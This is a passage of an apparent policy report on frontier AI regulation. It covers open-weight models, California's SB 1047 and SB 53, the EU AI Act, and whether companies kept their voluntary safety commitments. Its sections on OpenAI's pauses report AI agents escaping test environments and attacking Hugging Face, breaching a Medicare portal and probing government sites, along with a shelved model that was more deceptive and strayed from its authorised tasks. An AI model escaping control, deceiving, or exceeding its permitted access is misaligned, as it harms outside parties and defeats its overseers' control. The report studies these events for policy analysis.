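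Supporters of SB 1047 thought companies should keep some models closed. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that an open-weight release "can never be taken back", so a developer should face consequences if it publishes a model carelessly. Many signatories used open models in their own research. Better drafting could settle the argument about kill switches, but not whether a company should publish a model that would be dangerous without safeguards.

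### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The message does not mention open source. A law that addressed his first objection might have burdened open developers more, since many of them make smaller models.

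SB 1047's defeat still kept a liability rule for open releases out of California law, and its successor, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Wiener has since said Newsom should have signed SB 1047. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. SB 1047 would have required a report if a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The hack might have met that test, though OpenAI could have disputed that it increased the risk.

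### Europe's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act requires less paperwork from developers of open-source models. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that they need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and that those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing the weights reveals neither.

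The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, though it may include proportionate safety restrictions. Licences that allow only non-commercial use or add conditions for companies with very many users do not qualify. Meta's Llama licences would not qualify, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission.

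The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". Their developers must meet all of the Act's safety duties even if the licence is open, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of that class. The exemption therefore relieves open developers of duties they could meet fairly easily, but not of the ones that are hardest for them.

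The Commission's threshold for modified models is much like California's. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. They have to document only their own changes, unless the original was in the systemic-risk class, in which case they also take on the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not foresee the effects of so large a change, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

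The rule exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model for a hospital or a bank, and the Commission says few modifications currently reach the threshold. But it also exempts someone who removes a model's safeguards with a few hundred thousand tokens. That person could still face punishment under other laws for a crime committed with the model. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

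### What researchers do with open weights

Outside researchers can ask a closed model questions, but they usually can't examine how it produces the answers. With the weights, they can record the numbers a model computes between input and output, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Much of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, depends on experiments like this. Researchers can also fine-tune an open model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and others can repeat the experiment years later on the same weights. That may not be possible with a closed model, because the company hosting it can update or retire it.

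The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that finding weaknesses in open models helps developers secure closed ones too. Li added that computer science students learn on open models, and that universities already have far less data and computing power than large companies.

Many benefits come from models that frontier rules don't cover. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves offline on a farmer's phone. SB 1047 would have covered neither. Li conceded that academic models also fell below its threshold, though she thought better public funding might raise them above it.

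Research would lose the most if companies stopped publishing the weights of models near the frontier. Researchers could still use every model already released, but findings from an older model may not hold for a more capable one. Closed developers could make up for some of this loss by letting outsiders examine their models more deeply, but they would then choose who got access and might reject likely critics.

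### What an open model adds to existing dangers

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers should judge an open release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. A dangerous answer from an open model matters less if a search engine gives the same answer. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of success without the model and a 2.1 percent chance with it, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. The comparison should also account for existing defences and how easily people could strengthen them.

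SB 1047 went through several versions of this idea. An early draft counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee objected that this test might not count stabbings by a robot, since its maker could have used a knife just as easily. The final bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that harm from a weapon recipe a model assembled from obscure virology papers would still count, because most people could not assemble it themselves.

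A series of releases can add up to a large danger even if each one passes the test. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, that chance climbs from 2 to 3 percent. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so each becomes part of the baseline for the next. SB 1047's exclusion for public information partly dealt with this by not counting other covered models as public sources.

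Marginal risk can also come from the number of attacks. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month and 1 percent succeed, causing 10 breaches. If a cheap model lets them make 3,000 equally crude attempts, they cause 30 breaches. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and the centre said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

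This is evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks depended on open weights. Criminals who bought resold access evidently used models that companies host. A company can close such an account once it discovers it, but nobody can cut off a model running on the attacker's own computer.

### Three to six months behind

The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores to measure how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. On December 3, he put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

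Other measures show a similar gap. Mozilla's September report cites the research group Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the average gap between open and closed models. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months using tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. At that lag, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can.

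These measures cover general ability, and the gap in specific skills, such as finding software flaws, could be wider or narrower. Outsiders also can't compare open models with those that companies have not released. Still, a rule that made only closed developers add safeguards might protect the public for just a few months before an open model with similar abilities was released.

Those months can help defenders. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has called the period before powerful offensive abilities become widespread a "defenders window", in which frontier AI can help protect critical systems. A hospital that repairs its software during that time is safer even after an open model catches up. People's vulnerability to a new pathogen can't be fixed as quickly, so a short delay reduces biological risk less.

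### How long the exemptions would last

OpenAI would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers who work far from the frontier. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response. According to CSIS, Anthropic said its transparency proposal would apply "only to the largest AI systems and developers". Both companies' exemptions depend on a developer's size or its models' abilities, so they give no lasting protection to a large company that publishes a highly capable model.

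Lehane himself expects open models to approach today's frontier. Whether the rules would then cover them depends on how legislators define the exemption. If duties apply only to models at the current frontier, an open model that stays four months behind remains exempt indefinitely, even after it gains all the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. If duties begin at a fixed level of ability, open models will reach that level about four months after the first closed model. A revenue test would cover Amazon but could miss a smaller laboratory with a better model.

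Legislators who regulate capable open-weight models will have to decide how to handle duties that the developers cannot fulfil. For example, OpenAI proposes monitoring, which an open-weight developer could do on its own servers but not on anyone else's. One compromise is to require the developer to offer a model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights, so that it can watch for misuse and defenders can prepare. If serious problems appeared, the weights could stay private.

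An American rule of this kind would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own computers when Moonshot's are full. The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that offer models there, unless they clearly exclude the EU from their distribution terms. If they do, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. Regulators can then hold that company responsible for the product, but this does not address people who download the model and run it privately.

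## Whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Researchers found public evidence for only about half of what AI companies promised the White House in 2023, and much of what the companies have written since is too vague for outsiders to check. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, while OpenAI held back models to its own considerable disadvantage.

### The White House commitments

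*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, mostly because the commitments were ambiguous. The whole team settled those cases.

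The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The developers that matter most for catastrophic risk did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, where the average score was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 did not publish sufficient evidence that they did any of the three things the commitment covered, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average score,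 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made neither, so they got most of the points for this commitment automatically.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the score means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had. Companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, and describing their defences in detail might help thieves. Some signatories also do little model development, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them.

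Other features of the method make the scores too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. The researchers suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they changed because of it.

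### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit are longer and more specific than the White House commitments. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 that existed. Six other companies that had promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one.

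The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They gave equal weight to how well it identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for decisions. A firm commitment scored higher than wording such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16 and Cohere 8, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A better comparison is with what other AI companies have already agreed to. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting provisions that other AI companies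 already have.

Several gaps appear in nearly every framework:

- Almost no company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that it has not already listed.
- No company scores as much as 25 percent on defining how much risk it will accept. Many use words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.
- Plans for preventing loss of control mostly describe research that the company hopes to do.
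- Seven of the 12 frameworks do not mention internal audits of risk management.
- No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, so a company's score may not reflect how careful it is in practice. In their one example of a company that did not follow its framework, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third.

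These weaknesses limit what anyone can learn from a company's record. If a framework says the company may pause "as appropriate", the company can't break it by carrying on, so a high rate of compliance with such frameworks would be weak evidence of safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 was unusually firm. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones as models became more capable. According to the text quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

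The policy affected what Anthropic built. In its account of the 2026 revision, the company says it developed Claude Opus 4's filters against dangerous biological requests in order to meet its third safety level. The breaches it admitted to in the policy's first year were small. It reported, for example, finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some standard techniques out of other rounds.

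But the company also changed the requirements shortly before it had to meet them. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to use that level. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it. That may be right, but the company made that judgement itself.

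The larger change came on February 24, 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved many of the stronger measures for future models to the industry list, and wrote of the measures on that list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards.

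Anthropic's main reason was the race between developers. It argued that a careful company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave two further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

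Anthropic would still delay a model if it had a clear lead over everyone else. It would also do so if it had strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model was controlling the risk well, in which case it would at least match their controls. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, where a promise to pause would have mattered most.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its promise, because it changed the text before it had to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that a footnote to the old promise also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The paper adds that many people nevertheless believed the promise was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

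The timing makes the change look worse. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that reaching it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy raised the threshold much higher, to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had separately promised to do.

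Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted Anthropic would really pause, and they thought an honest, weaker promise was better than one the company would not keep. The old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. The new one requires regular reports on overall risk, including from models the company uses only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and had changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

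Both views may be right. The revision probably gave outsiders a more accurate picture of what Anthropic would do, but it also showed that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it starts to look too burdensome. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise instead of a law lost that protection without a vote or a hearing.

Anthropic has since done some things that the new policy did not strictly require. One of its non-binding goals was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. On November 30, it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,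 reports that the company will use the time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic held back a model nine months after it had dropped the language about pausing. The delay may have cost the company less than it had feared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected the model to sell just as well in the new year, or may have welcomed a lower risk of an expensive accident.

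### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's record is the best evidence that a developer will make real sacrifices without a law requiring it. Thousands of its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and stopped it.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely during training and tests, and estimated that this would add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

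OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to having sufficient safeguards for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even during development. In cybersecurity, a model at this level can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

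But the framework did not prevent the July attack. Astra played no part in it, so the damage came from models that OpenAI had not classed as Critical. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. A company can keep its written commitments and still have an accident, because the commitments may cover the wrong models or require too little.

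The improvements announced in August were also not enough. On September 20, an agent in a closed test found a way to send questions to a public chatbot on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. The company has said it expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

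OpenAI then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

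This decision is stronger evidence for voluntary restraint than the July pause. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had urgent reasons of its own to stop, since another attack could have brought more lawsuits and it did not yet control its own test systems. GPT-6.1 Astra had not caused a public disaster, yet the company gave up at least a month of sales of a model it had already paid to develop.

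### Who finds out, and who decides

OpenAI has also published technical reports on its agents' misbehaviour, including cases that nobody outside the company had noticed. California's law did not require it to report even the Hugging Face attack, which fell below the law's threshold. Kahn writes that the company has acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia or exposed users' private images.

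These reports are valuable, but they arrived late and may be incomplete. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Outsiders have also found possible incidents before OpenAI described them. Transluce, an independent research group, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange in September. It also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the Department of Education claim when Condon (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

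Even with full disclosure, outsiders would have no common standard for judging a company's response. In August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after the company mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Fortune (2026) found the two companies' explanations similar because both partly blamed their training methods, yet only one company stopped some of its training. Either decision could have been right, because the companies' systems and safeguards differed, but nobody outside had the authority to decide. Both companies have since let in outside assessors, on terms that the companies agreed to.

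OpenAI was also rewriting its framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Updating it was reasonable, but it meant that OpenAI could replace the standard as well as decide whether it had met it.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In the programme's first decade, members mostly assessed themselves and faced no explicit penalties for falling short.

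Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. The industry became cleaner overall, but members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions, because poor performers can join and benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

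Later research complicates this result. In two 2013 studies of plants between 1988 and 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent but cut their accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. This fits Trout's distinction between AI failures that cost a developer business and those that hurt outsiders.

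Nuclear operators have a better record. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The government also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO accounts for only part of the decline.

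*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant, which gave each utility a reason to care about the worst performer. But peer pressure was not always enough. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that management was to blame, and the top executives left the following year.

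| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the members themselves | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Mostly the developers, with some outside assessors |
| What a poor performer faces | No explicit penalty | Bad grades, higher premiums, attention from the regulator | Bad publicity, departing staff, lawsuits |
| Safety regulator that can stop operations | None for breaches of the codes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None in the United States |
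| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

The most easily overlooked difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. In the 1980s most American utilities had local monopolies, and regulators often let them recover safety spending through electricity prices. A utility could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival. Frontier developers can lose customers to less careful competitors, so an AI version of INPO would need stronger penalties than the original to produce the same care. As with the utilities, though, a disaster caused by any one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them.

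### Restraint under the threat of a law

Sam Altman said in August that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*). Supporters of voluntary frameworks can cite the pauses that followed, though advocates of regulation can answer that OpenAI was behaving well because Congress was watching.

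The calculation behind keeping a promise shows how both could be true. The company in the earlier example would lose $100 million by delaying a model and has a one-in-two chance of being caught if it doesn't, so it waits only if getting caught would cost more than $200 million. If getting caught would cost it $120 million in lost customers and staff, plus $100 million from a stricter law that Congress would pass in response, the total is $220 million and it waits. Without the threat of a law, getting caught would cost only $120 million, and it releases the model without waiting. The delay is voluntary, since no statute requires it, but it would not happen without the threat.

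Pollution data suggest that such threats matter. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They used membership as a measure of how likely stricter rules were. But membership could also reflect local customers' preferences, so the evidence is indirect.

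In explaining its February revision, Anthropic also linked its weaker commitments to the poor prospects for regulation. The company had hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time its policy called for the most demanding safeguards, and it listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the causes of the change.

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down when the second pause began, and the office of Representative Ted Lieu was publicising a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. But President Trump said that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause, after several senior safety staff had already gone. The company was also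 preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack by its agents could have frightened investors.

Outsiders cannot separate these motives, and OpenAI's leaders may also have been sincerely worried. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies would do the same if legislators promised not to regulate them. The best test would be a commercially damaging delay by a company with a rival close behind, no recent scandal and no law likely to pass. None of the cases from 2026 meets all three conditions.

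## What the binding rules in force require and what they have changed

Two binding laws already applied to frontier developers when they paused their work in 2026. The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its main duties don't apply until 2028. The record of binding rules is therefore short and comes mostly from California, and California's law did not cover the best-known incident of 2026.

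### Four laws side by side

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California |
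| **Main duties** | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Much like California, without whistleblower protection | Much like California, plus a yearly audit |
| **Incident deadline** | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
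| **Outside checks** | The Code calls for outside model evaluations, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million; up to $3 million for repeats in some summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
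| **Start** | August 2025; fines from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

Published summaries of these laws contain some errors and disagreements. CSIS says Illinois gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, but the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed allows only 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts New York's cap on fines at $1 million per violation, while other summaries mention $3 million for repeat violations.

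The EU's law is the broadest. Using Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold and about 15 more above only the EU's. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, if a developer does not comply, restrict the model or order its recall from the European market. No American state has given its officials that power. The Code, unlike the Act itself, requires outside evaluations, but a signatory can skip one if its model resembles another already judged safe enough or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

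The three state laws share the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois copied California's definition of "catastrophic risk" almost word for word. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

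California's law requires every developer above the computing threshold to publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also write a framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The penalty clause covers only these large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

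New York's legislature gave its regulator more room to act than California's did. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, make rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in that state's law, and only the legislature can adopt them.

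### A company's own words, made enforceable

The central duty in all three state laws is unusual because a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework but decides for itself what the framework requires.

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A framework can therefore satisfy the law even if it is vague, for instance by letting executives release a model whenever they consider the remaining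 risk acceptable.

The law still binds companies in ways a voluntary promise does not. A company can no longer go without a framework or leave out an awkward subject such as internal use. It must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. If it redacts a document to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own rules.

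California took the same approach to website privacy two decades earlier. A law that took effect in 2004 required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, but mostly let the companies decide what protections to offer. Privacy policies became nearly universal, but many were long and vague, and few customers read them, so the requirement did little by itself to limit what companies collected. Frontier frameworks are read more closely, because there are only about a dozen and specialists compare them line by line. But lawyers have the same reason to draft them loosely, since a company must follow what it publishes.

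### Eight minutes of revenue

The fines are small compared with the sums at stake. A California fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which is running at $65 billion a year. In the earlier example, a company would delay its model only if getting caught would cost more than $200 million. If it would lose $120 million in customers and staff, the fine raises the total to $121 million, and the company still releases the model.

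The EU's maximum fine for a company with that turnover would be $1.95 billion, many times what it would take to change the decision if the company expected the Commission to impose it. California's fine could also grow, because SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations and no court has ruled on the question. If a court counted each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, the fine could reach $100 million in a little over three months.

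SB 53 may deter companies more by raising the chance that violations are discovered. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection from punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

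Some of these limits came late in the bill's passage. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. According to CSIS, a requirement for outside evaluators was added to the bill in July 2025 but left out of the final text. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry. A higher fine and a duty to hire evaluators would have addressed two of the weaknesses that became visible within a year.

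### What companies have published since

SB 53 has probably changed the behaviour of leading developers less than that of companies that would rather not publish. Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field", so companies that already published frameworks and test results had little to add. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, it broke only its own commitment. CSIS counts Grok 4 among the models above the law's threshold, and since January 2026 large developers have had to publish their risk assessments for such models by the day of release.

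In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. Two months later it revised the voluntary policy and withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 allows penalties for a company that ignores its compliance framework, but the company can weaken the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification. Anthropic could therefore have removed the pause promise even if it had been in the compliance framework.

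In the best-known allegation of a breach, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "High", and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI denied any breach. It said those safeguards were for models that combined such capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework was ambiguous. California has not publicly settled the point. The duty to comply will mean little if the state accepts a company's reading of its own ambiguous framework, but companies will put less in their frameworks if the state always takes the stricter reading.

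No fine under any of the four laws appears to be public. Officials may have resolved cases privately, but outsiders can't easily find out. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state, normally every three months, are also confidential. Developers seldom disclose how much computation they used, so outsiders often have to guess whether a model is covered. Pho reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first yearly summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027.

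### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

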